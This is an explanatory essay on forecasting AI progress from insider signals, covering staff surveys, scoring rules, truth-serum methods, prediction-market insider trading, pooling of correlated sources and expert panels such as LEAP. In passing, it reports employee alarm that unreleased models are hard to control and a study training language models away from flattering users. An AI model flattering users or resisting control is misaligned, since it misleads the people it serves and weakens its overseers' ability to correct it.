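One of Anthropic's earlier surveys shows what to avoid. Its February 2026 Risk Report used staff answers to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations.

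METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that only 16 people took part. Even if a company chose 16 staff at random and all of them said no, as many as 17% of its staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. One miscounted answer also matters a great deal in a sample that small.

A survey that would help a forecaster could follow these rules:

- Choose at least 100 people at random from all technical staff, including those who rarely use the newest model. With 100 answers, the margin of error on a percentage is about 10 points either way. Report how many people declined, and leave missing answers missing.
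- Ask about value over a fixed period, such as how long last month's work would have taken without AI if the result had to be equally valuable. Name the comparison, because "without any AI" and "with last year's AI" are different questions.
- Have people list what they worked on before they estimate a gain, and let them enter any number, including one below 1.
- Collect answers privately, so that nobody sees a colleague's number first.
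- Put the same questions to managers or to researchers who study productivity, as METR recommends. They may be better placed than the employees themselves to judge what the extra output is worth.
- Return to the same people every few months and compare their earlier forecasts with what they now report.
- Publish the wording, the number of respondents, the median and the spread, even if the company has to keep the details of its research secret.
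- Keep it short, since many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue.

A company could also test whether a sample of the answers is accurate. METR suggests randomly taking AI tools away from some respondents for a month. Anthropic would lose a lot of work that way. If its staff really are 12 times as productive with AI, each person without it would do 11 months' worth of unaided work less. A less disruptive test would randomly withhold only the newest internal model for a week or two. Managers would then compare the two groups' work without knowing who had used the model.

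## Rewarding truthful reports with scores, peer comparison and markets

Even a well-designed staff survey gives employees little reason to answer honestly. Someone who privately expects a model to disappoint can say it will be superb and lose nothing. Paying people for their answers can change this if honest answers pay best. The payment can depend on what later happens, on what colleagues say, or on a market price.

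### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability she believes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so it is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) uses a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, but it ranks yes-or-no forecasts in the same order.

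Suppose an employee believes there is a 70% chance that her company will release a model by March. If she says 90%, her Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.01 if the model comes out and 0.81 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If she says 70%, she expects 0.21.

| Probability she states | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
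| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Minus infinity |

Her expected Brier score is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², where r is the probability she states, so any departure from 70% makes it worse. Some reasonable-looking formulas don't have this property. If the company paid her r dollars when the model came out and 1 − r dollars when it didn't, she would expect 0.3 + 0.4r dollars, and would maximize that by claiming to be certain the model would come out.

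The Brier score penalises small lies very little. Suppose a company pays an employee $1,000 multiplied by one minus her score. Overstating the probability by 10 points costs her only $10 on average. If she also gains $4 for every point she adds, perhaps because her managers like optimists, she will overstate it by 20 points. The company would have to multiply the payment by ten to cut this to 2 points.

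Forecasts also can't be scored until the outcome is known, which for many questions about AI is too late to motivate the forecaster. An employee has little reason to care about a score that arrives in 2047, long after she has changed jobs. METR's staff may never find out how good their forecasts about a 32-hour time horizon were. A forecast of human extinction, such as Evan Hubinger's, is an extreme case, because nobody could collect a reward for having predicted it. A forecaster who cared only about the reward should therefore say 0%.

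Other questions have answers that only the company can see, such as whether an internal model has doubled the pace of the company's research. The company could score its staff on these questions, but outsiders would have to trust it to judge the answers fairly. An evaluator with access could judge them instead. Asking about the next three months avoids a long wait for answers, but someone who is good at predicting next quarter's benchmark scores may have no special insight into 2030.

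### Scoring an answer against colleagues' answers

Other methods need no outcome, because they compare people's answers with each other. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published one called the Bayesian truth serum. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that it asks each person what they believe and how they think everyone else will answer. A similar method, peer prediction, asks only one question, but the organiser must already know what respondents believed before they saw their private evidence.

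Prelec's method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The main part of the score, the information score, is ln(actual share / predicted share), where the actual share is the proportion of people who gave that answer and the predicted share is the geometric mean of people's predictions. Suppose 30% of staff answer yes to a question, and everyone predicted 15%. Each person who said yes earns ln(0.30/0.15) = ln 2 = 0.69, and each person who said no earns ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19.

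A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers. Here everyone loses 0.07 for predicting that 15% would say yes when 30% did. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the scores sum to zero when the two parts have equal weight, as they do here. Each person who said yes ends up with 0.62, and each of the others with −0.27.

Peer comparison rewards honesty because a person's own experience is a clue to what colleagues have seen. Suppose each employee tries a new internal model once on a hard kind of task, and everyone starts by giving it a 50% chance of being good at such tasks. The model will succeed for 40% of staff if it is good and for 10%, by luck, if it isn't. An employee who sees a success should raise the probability to 80% and answer yes, while one who sees a failure should lower it to 40% and answer no. The first should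 predict that 34% of colleagues will say yes, and the second 22%.

| | If the model is good at the task | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who answer yes | 40% | 10% |
| Average prediction of that share | 27% | 23% |
| Majority answer | No | No |
| Answer more common than predicted | Yes | No |

If everyone else is honest, an employee can expect a higher information score for telling the truth than for lying. One who saw a success can expect 0.17 for saying yes and −0.12 for saying no. One who saw a failure can expect 0.02 for saying no and −0.33 for saying yes.

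The table also shows how to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how others would answer. Most people who wrongly said yes expected others to agree, and many who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also expected most people to say yes. The correct answer, "no", was therefore more common than predicted.

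The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, according to MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. If a majority vote got 30 questions in 100 wrong, the rule would get about 24 wrong. But somebody already knew the answers to most of these questions, whereas nobody yet knows what AI will do in 2030. The rule should therefore help more in finding out what a company's current models can do than in predicting distant milestones.

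Its assumptions are also hard to satisfy inside an AI company. Respondents need to share a prior, so that they disagree only because they have seen different evidence. If some staff answer yes because they already believed in short timelines when they joined, the method will count their prior belief as private evidence. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) adds two more conditions, a large group and conditional independence, which means that once the truth is known, one person's evidence reveals nothing further about a colleague's. Staff who all watched the same demonstration don't meet the independence condition.

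Collusion is a further problem. Suppose 20% of staff want the answer to be yes, and they agree to predict that nobody will say yes. The other 80% correctly predict 20%. The average prediction is then 16%, below the actual 20%, so yes becomes the surprisingly popular answer without any evidence behind it. MIT News describes this kind of manipulation as possible but very hard to carry out. That seems right for a crowd of strangers, but colleagues could easily coordinate in a group chat.

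The economist Aurelien Baillon pointed out that the rule also picks the majority's answer if respondents have no idea what others think and predict an even split. Employees whose company keeps teams' work secret from each other could be in that position.

AI researchers have put these ideas to other uses. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses Prelec's score, computed over groups of 64 responses, to train language models not to flatter users. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) applies the surprisingly popular rule to machine-learning labels. The MIT Neuroeconomics Lab's *Bayesian Truth Serum* mentions a political forecasting project funded by US intelligence, which is closer to forecasting AI progress.

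A company could try the method by adding just one question to its next staff poll: "What share of your colleagues will say yes?" The method would produce an answer but no probability, so a forecaster would still have to estimate the answer's likelihood ratio.

### How a trade carries knowledge into a price

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means that traders give the event roughly a 70% chance. Mondaq's *Reading The Tea Leaves* (2026) cites an estimate that monthly trading in prediction markets rose from just over $2 billion in August 2025 to $22.2 billion in February 2026, most of it on Polymarket and Kalshi.

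Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a model is released costs 70 cents, and an employee is 95% sure that it will pay out. If she buys 10,000 contracts for $7,000, she expects to receive $9,500, a gain of $2,500. Her buying pushes the price up, and other people can learn from that without her telling them anything.

The rising price also limits the buyer's profit. If it climbs steadily from 70 to 90 cents while she buys, she pays 80 cents on average and expects to gain $1,500. A forecaster who had agreed with the market at 70% and trusts the new price would move to 90%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the forecaster can't see why the price moved. The buyer might have been an employee, a fan with a theory, or a trader copying someone else's large bet.

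Distant dates are a problem for markets too. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest, a dollar due in four years is worth 82 cents today. Even someone certain of the outcome shouldn't pay more than that, so the price will understate the probability.

### The OpenAI trades

OpenAI told its staff in early 2026 that it had dismissed an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", naming Polymarket as an example. Wired reported this in February, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

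Wired also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain under wallet addresses instead of names, so anybody can search them for patterns. Unusual Whales used factors such as each wallet's age, history and bet sizes to flag 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The events included the releases of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's browser. In the 40 hours before the browser came out, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after Sam Altman's removal as chief executive in November 2023, another new wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet again.

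The dismissal is good evidence that at least one employee traded on company secrets. The wallet analysis is weaker evidence because it doesn't identify any of the owners. The 13 wallets could belong to one person, and that person could be an employee, an employee's friend or an outsider who had noticed a public hint.

Luck can also produce suspicious-looking wallets. If 100 new wallets each bet on a different long shot priced at 25 cents, about 25 will win by chance, and an analyst who looks only at winners will see 25 new wallets with perfect records. Chance is a less convincing explanation when 13 new wallets back the same outcome within 40 hours, but ruling it out would require knowing how many new wallets bet the other way.

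A study of military bets has the same difficulty. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, found 152 wallets that won 97.2% of the time and made $8 million. But the researchers started with wallets that had already won a long-shot bet, which guarantees an impressive record. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the group, also cautioned that large traders and bots often copy unusual bets.

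### Whether insider trading improves forecasts

People who defend insider trading in prediction markets point out that commodity markets depend on private information. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* gives the example of a farmer who trades grain futures based on his own crop outlook. His trades make the price more accurate, and an AI company's employee could likewise improve a market's forecast of a release date. This argument would be strong if accuracy today were the only concern.

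But insiders' profits come from other traders, who may leave. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the event has a 50% chance, and 20% of traders already know the result while the rest buy or sell at random. To break even, a dealer has to sell the contract at 60 cents and buy it at 40, because one buyer in five knows that the event will happen and one seller in five knows that it won't. If half of the traders know the result, the prices become 75 and 25 cents. Each trade then reveals more, but an ordinary person with a useful opinion has to pay 25 cents too much to bet on it. If these people leave, the insiders could have nobody to trade with.

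Being able to trade also gives employees a reason to mislead people. The employee in the earlier example expected to gain $2,500 by buying at 70 cents. If she first spread a rumour of a delay and the price fell to 50 cents, she could expect to gain $4,500. Forecasters who read both rumours and prices would then have less reliable rumours, at least until she had finished buying.

Bets are also more useful to forecasters when they give the public more warning. The bets on OpenAI's browser came less than two days before the launch. Even if insiders placed all of them, so little warning would barely help somebody forecasting AI progress.

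### What the rules allow

US regulators treat much of this trading as fraud under Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees these markets. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that a trader breaks this rule by using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, such as an employer. An AI company's employee who has promised confidentiality and bets on a launch date would appear to fit that description, unlike a stranger who correctly guesses the date from public job adverts.

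By autumn 2026 the CFTC had brought four cases:

- In April it sued Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier whom prosecutors also charged. He allegedly turned $33,034 of bets into a gain of about $410,000 using classified information about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He has pleaded not guilty.
- In May it sued Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer who also faces criminal charges. He allegedly made about $1.2 million by betting on the company's unpublished list of top searches, according to National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*.
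- Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator, agreed to pay more than $172,000 to settle charges that he bet on what President Trump would say.
- The former congressman George Santos settled a case over bets on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The CFTC accused him of manipulation, because he had made misleading statements about his plans. It did not accuse him of insider trading, since the information was his own.

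Spagnuolo's case is the closest to the OpenAI one, and it may settle how broadly the rule applies. His lawyers argue that he traded outside the United States. Defendants can also argue that a contract falls outside the CFTC's authority if the event has no economic consequence. That defence looks stronger for a list of popular searches than for the launch of a major AI model, which could affect the revenue of several large companies.

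Some platforms' rules ban trading that federal law may not, according to The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026). Kalshi compares traders' names with lists of people connected to an event. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and, by its own account, more than that in the first quarter of 2026. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that visible trades make insiders easy to catch. He says that about 100 people complained within minutes of Santos's trades, according to The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026). But Santos was a famous man betting on himself, and an unknown engineer using a friend's account would attract far fewer complaints.

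The CFTC published a rule on 23 November 2026 that will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities. It takes effect on 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, though some requirements start later that year. Jarvis (2026), in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*, reports that the agency has also sent the White House a broader final rule on its oversight of prediction markets. Several states are fighting the CFTC in court over who may regulate the platforms.

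If these measures deter employees, sudden price moves will become weaker evidence of inside knowledge, just as rumours do when insiders are afraid to talk.

### Why markets cover release dates better than capabilities

Contracts on AI products are now common on both platforms, as The Information has noted, but most concern events with a public date. In October 2026, for example, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* counted more than a dozen Polymarket contracts on Anthropic's planned share sale. The one on timing had attracted $6 million, and traders on Kalshi could bet on which bank would lead the sale. The outcomes of these bets will be public, and the bets will pay out soon.

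"Anthropic has an internal model that can run a research project alone" would make a poor contract by comparison. Traders could disagree about what counts as a research project, and the people who know whether such a model exists aren't allowed to reveal it. An exchange could base the contract on an announcement instead, but traders would then be predicting what the company decides to announce.

Release dates are also an unreliable guide to capabilities. Suppose the price of a "released by 31 March" contract on a new model falls from 60 to 40 cents. The model may have turned out worse than the company hoped, or it may be so capable that the safety team wants more time. OpenAI has acknowledged that its new safety requirements could slow releases, so the second explanation is realistic. A forecaster who reads every delay as a technical failure could move her estimate of the company's abilities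 in the wrong direction.

Markets could work better for capabilities that produce publicly checkable results. A contract on whether anybody would publish a computer-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 would have had a clear answer within a day of Levent Alpöge's announcement. Exchanges could write similar contracts for other open problems in mathematics. Forecasters would learn little from the prices about AI's abilities in work that is harder to check, such as choosing which experiment to run next.

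## Combining signals that share sources

An employee who is excited about a new model can talk to a reporter, answer a Slack poll and bet on the release date. A forecaster who reads the article, the poll and the market price then has three signals that come from one person's experience. If she treats them as separate evidence, she will change her forecast far too much, so she has to estimate how much they overlap before she combines them.

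### The effective number of sources

Two sources overlap to the extent that their errors are correlated. A correlation (ρ) of 0 means one source's error doesn't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means they always make the same error.

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. If n people make independent estimates, each with an error variance of σ², their average has a variance of σ²/n. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which is larger. The effective number of sources is the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate:

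effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 24 sources have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.3, they are equivalent to 24/(1 + 23 × 0.3), or about 3, independent sources. Adding more sources with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

| Correlation | 2 sources | 10 sources | 24 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 24 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
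| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

A forecaster can rarely measure the correlation ρ, but a rough guess at it is often more useful than an exact count of sources. When ρ is 0.6, a reporter's account based on 24 sources is barely more informative than one based on 10.

Mills's Axios report on unreleased models rests on more than two dozen sources and concerns two companies. Suppose 12 of them work at each company. Colleagues see the same tests and read the same internal posts, so we might assume a correlation of 0.5 between colleagues and 0.1 between people at different companies. The 24 sources would then count as 3.1 independent ones. If all 24 worked at one company, they would count as 1.9, only slightly more than two people from different companies (1.8).

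A reporter can use this to decide whom to call next. Two colleagues count as 1.3 sources. Ten more people from the same company would raise that to 1.8, but one person from the other company would raise it to 2.0.

The correlation also depends on the claim. When Mills's sources call the models hard to control, many of them may be thinking of the same few tests. With a correlation of 0.8, the 24 sources count as 1.2 independent ones. The earlier example gave one well-informed source on this question a likelihood ratio of 2.4. Log-odds from independent sources add, so 1.2 such sources have a ratio of about 3, and a forecaster who started at 40% should move to 66%, compared with 62% for a single source.

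### Copies, cascades and circular rumours

TRT Haber's *Axios* and HuffPost Greece's *OpenAI και Anthropic* retell Mills's report in Turkish and Greek, so like the English retellings they add no new sources. Both credit Axios, but the automatic summary at the top of the Greek article doesn't, so someone reading only the summary could mistake the article for a separate investigation. Claims can also become stronger when repeated. Mills attributed the alarm to "many employees", while Senator Brian Schatz, whose reaction IBTimes UK reports, described it as nearly universal. The commentator Andrew Curran's account of his own contacts is more useful, though some of them may also have talked to Mills.

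People can end up repeating each other even when everyone reasons well. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens and called the result an information cascade. Suppose employees post one after another whether they think a new model is a breakthrough. Each starts out thinking a breakthrough is 50% likely, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Anyone who finds the total evidence evenly balanced goes with their own evidence.

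If the first two people say yes, a third whose own evidence points to no is outnumbered two to one and says yes too. The fourth knows the third would have said yes either way, so he learns nothing from that answer and faces the same choice as the third. He and everyone after him say yes, whatever their own evidence.

Such a cascade settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, while a majority of 25 people who answered privately would be wrong about 2% of the time. A row of 25 yeses contains only the first two people's evidence, so its likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4, which is enough to move a forecaster from 50% to 84%.

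A rumour can also return to where it started and look like confirmation. An employee might share a guess with a friend at another company, who repeats it to a blogger without naming the source. When the blogger posts it, the employee's colleagues may think an outsider has independently reached the same conclusion. The Navier–Stokes rumour could have misled people similarly. OpenAI began its project after hearing that others had made progress, so anyone who then heard about the project might have taken it as a second sign that the problem was within reach.

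The best protection is to ask each source who told them and when. A source who knew before the first public post can't have got the story from it. If two accounts contain the same odd phrase or the same wrong number, they probably have a common origin.

### What people thought before they talked

A person's independent impression is what she would believe based only on her own evidence and reasoning. Her overall belief also takes into account what other people think. Both are useful, but pooling several overall beliefs can count the same evidence many times.

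Suppose three employees each start by giving a milestone a 20% chance. One sees an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 4 and moves to 50%. The other two have seen nothing, but they trust her and move to 50% as well. An outsider who also starts at 20% hears 50% from all three. If he credits each of them with separate evidence, he multiplies his odds by 4 three times and arrives at 94%. If they had instead told him their independent impressions, which were 50%, 20% and 20%, he would have correctly arrived at 50%.

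A forecaster who can question only one insider should ask for her overall belief, because it includes what she has learned from colleagues. If he can question several, he should ask for their independent impressions. People may struggle to separate their impressions from their overall beliefs afterwards, as Eli Lifland did with his 2024 change of mind, so it helps to get their numbers before they discuss the question.

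### Choosing a pooling rule

Suppose three people give a claim probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. Their log-odds are −2.20, −0.85 and 0.41, which average −0.88.

| Pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 33% |
| Median | 30% |
| Average of log-odds | 29% |
| Average of log-odds, extremized by a factor of 1.5 | 21% |

The first three rules differ more when somebody gives an extreme answer. If the first person had said 0.1% instead of 10%, the simple average would fall only to 30% and the median would stay at 30%, but the average of log-odds would fall to 8%. Such a large fall is reasonable if he has strong evidence, but it is a serious mistake if he only wanted to sound dismissive. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have developed many rules that are more refined, but that a simple median does quite well across contexts.

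Extremizing means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. Satopää and colleagues derived a rule of this kind in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014). When they tested it on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, it did better than several widely used alternatives.

Extremizing works when people hold different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each sees a separate experiment with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each then forecasts 67%, so any average of their forecasts is also 67%. But someone who had seen all three experiments would have odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. Multiplying the average log-odds by 3 gives the same result. If all three people had seen the same experiment, 67% would already be right and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident.

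For a group that starts at 50%, the right factor roughly equals the effective number of sources. Three people with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 sources, so the factor of 1.5 in the table would suit them. Staff at one AI company probably need a factor close to 1. A factor of 3 might suit an employee, a chip supplier and an outside evaluator who have never shared information with each other.

The usual formula can go badly wrong if the group didn't start at 50%. Suppose the people who said 10%, 30% and 60% had all started at 5%. Then even the person at 10% has seen evidence for the claim. The forecaster should move the pooled probability further from 5%, which gives 54% instead of 21% with the same factor of 1.5. Many claims about breakthroughs start out improbable, so a forecaster who extremizes away from 50% could treat good evidence for them as evidence against them.

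### Weighting people by their record

Another approach gives more weight to people who have been accurate before. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For each question, they give a median estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true answer. The method scores each expert on how well these probabilities match the results and on how narrow the ranges are. It multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can give no weight to experts whose accuracy score is too low.

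Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that used the method. They set the weights using some of the test questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy with the narrowness of the forecast ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on accuracy alone. This is good evidence for the method in fields that have suitable test questions.

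Selecting the best forecasters also seems to help when the forecasters are AI systems. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best forecasting bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. An organiser can benefit from this only by picking the ten bots in advance, which requires a record of their past performance.

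AI insiders' forecasting records are mostly too short to show much about how good they are. Suppose a good forecaster gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and a mediocre one gets 60%. The good forecaster is only 1.6 times as likely as the mediocre one to get exactly four out of five right, and about 6 times as likely to get exactly 16 out of 20. Few insiders have published 20 precise forecasts that have come due. Even 20 forecasts would amount to far fewer independent tests if most of them depended on whether AI progress was fast.

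Companies could build such a record quickly by asking staff to predict the results of finished experiments that only a few colleagues have seen, and scoring the answers the same week.

### The LEAP panel

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs the best available comparison with insiders. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people roughly every month. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys in 2025: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

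Experts receive about $167 per survey and can win further prizes for accuracy, which is scored with proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Their answers are therefore more trustworthy than numbers that staff type quickly into a chat channel.

Few of the experts have access to unreleased models. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave their answers extra weight, raising their share to 16%, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences between the lab staff who replied and those who didn't. A small group also has a limited effect on a median. Even if every lab employee gave an earlier date than everyone else, doubling their share from 8% to 16% would only move the panel's median from the 46th to about the 40th percentile of the other experts'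 answers.

These are the panel's median answers from two surveys between April and June 2026, as given in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
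| Year in which the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year by which the US, UK or EU is as likely as not to have restricted a model's first release on safety grounds | 2030 | 2030 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% |

People often repeat the first row without its condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, she gave a 25% chance that they agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the medians come from separate questions.

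Murphy and colleagues contrast such answers with those of AI company leaders, who predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Some of the gap comes from different definitions. LEAP's definition requires AGI to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a human. A leader could be right to predict a "country of geniuses" in 2028, and a panelist could also be right that AI won't meet LEAP's definition until years later. Still, different definitions seem unlikely to explain a gap of two decades.

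The two sides also disagree about danger. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The panel considered a smaller catastrophe, one that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Even assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave AI a 5% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2050.

Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between industry experts, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists, so this isn't a dispute between everyone in the industry and everyone outside it. Company leaders may be unusual even within the industry, or the most optimistic staff may have ignored the invitation to join the panel. We can't tell which from these data, because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

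### The critique of the scenario question

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents who expected AI to stall had to choose this scenario, and the critic thought the description might have raised their expectations. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

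The second, stronger objection is that the Institute reported the answers as probabilities, including a "23% chance" of rapid progress, when the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance. She expects 80% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 4% if it doesn't, so she answers 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, or 23%. Another expert is certain that progress will be ambiguous but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid, so he also answers 23%, even though he gives rapid progress no chance.

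The Institute corrected its wording within weeks. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Anyone who still cites the figure as the probability of rapid progress, or compares it with a company leader's probability, is misusing it.

The report defends the question because it lets the Institute reward accuracy on something no public statistic measures. METR (2025) faced a similar problem when it worked with the Institute on a survey about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. It defined the outcome by what a hypothetical expert panel would conclude about the models' relative economic value. This is reasonable as long as readers know what the forecast is about.

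Good Judgment, the forecasting firm that supplies LEAP's superforecasters, has also complained about how the Institute presents its results. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the summary of the fifth survey left out the nuance of the full report. The survey had asked when AI would beat superforecasters, so the firm had a commercial interest in the answer.

A larger panel can't fix a badly worded question, because the wording pushes everyone's answer in the same direction. The critical post cites a 2023 survey in which the Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Small probabilities of catastrophe, whether from panels or insiders, therefore need much more caution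 than forecasts of next year's benchmark scores.

### How well panels have predicted AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, but had solved three between them. The forecast was clearly too low, though ability rose less than the scores imply.

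The forecasts of time horizons also look too low. While the spring 2026 survey was still open, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, nearly the 3.4 hours that the median expert had expected by the end of the year. Growth from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' median forecast for reaching 8 hours was 2030. Either they expected a sharp slowdown or they didn't check one answer against the other. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 fits the trend better.

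The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case to score. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The early proof doesn't make that forecast wrong, but spreading the 60% evenly over the period would have put only about 5% before the end of 2026. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%, so the median alone doesn't show how widely they disagreed or how close some of them came.

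In an older tournament, held in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's scores on three benchmarks and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that AI experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But all four depended on how fast AI models improved. If their correlation is 0.7, they count as only 1.3 independent tests, and the ratio falls to about 4.

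Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the existing trend. A forecaster should therefore include the trend line as a source when pooling opinions about AI.

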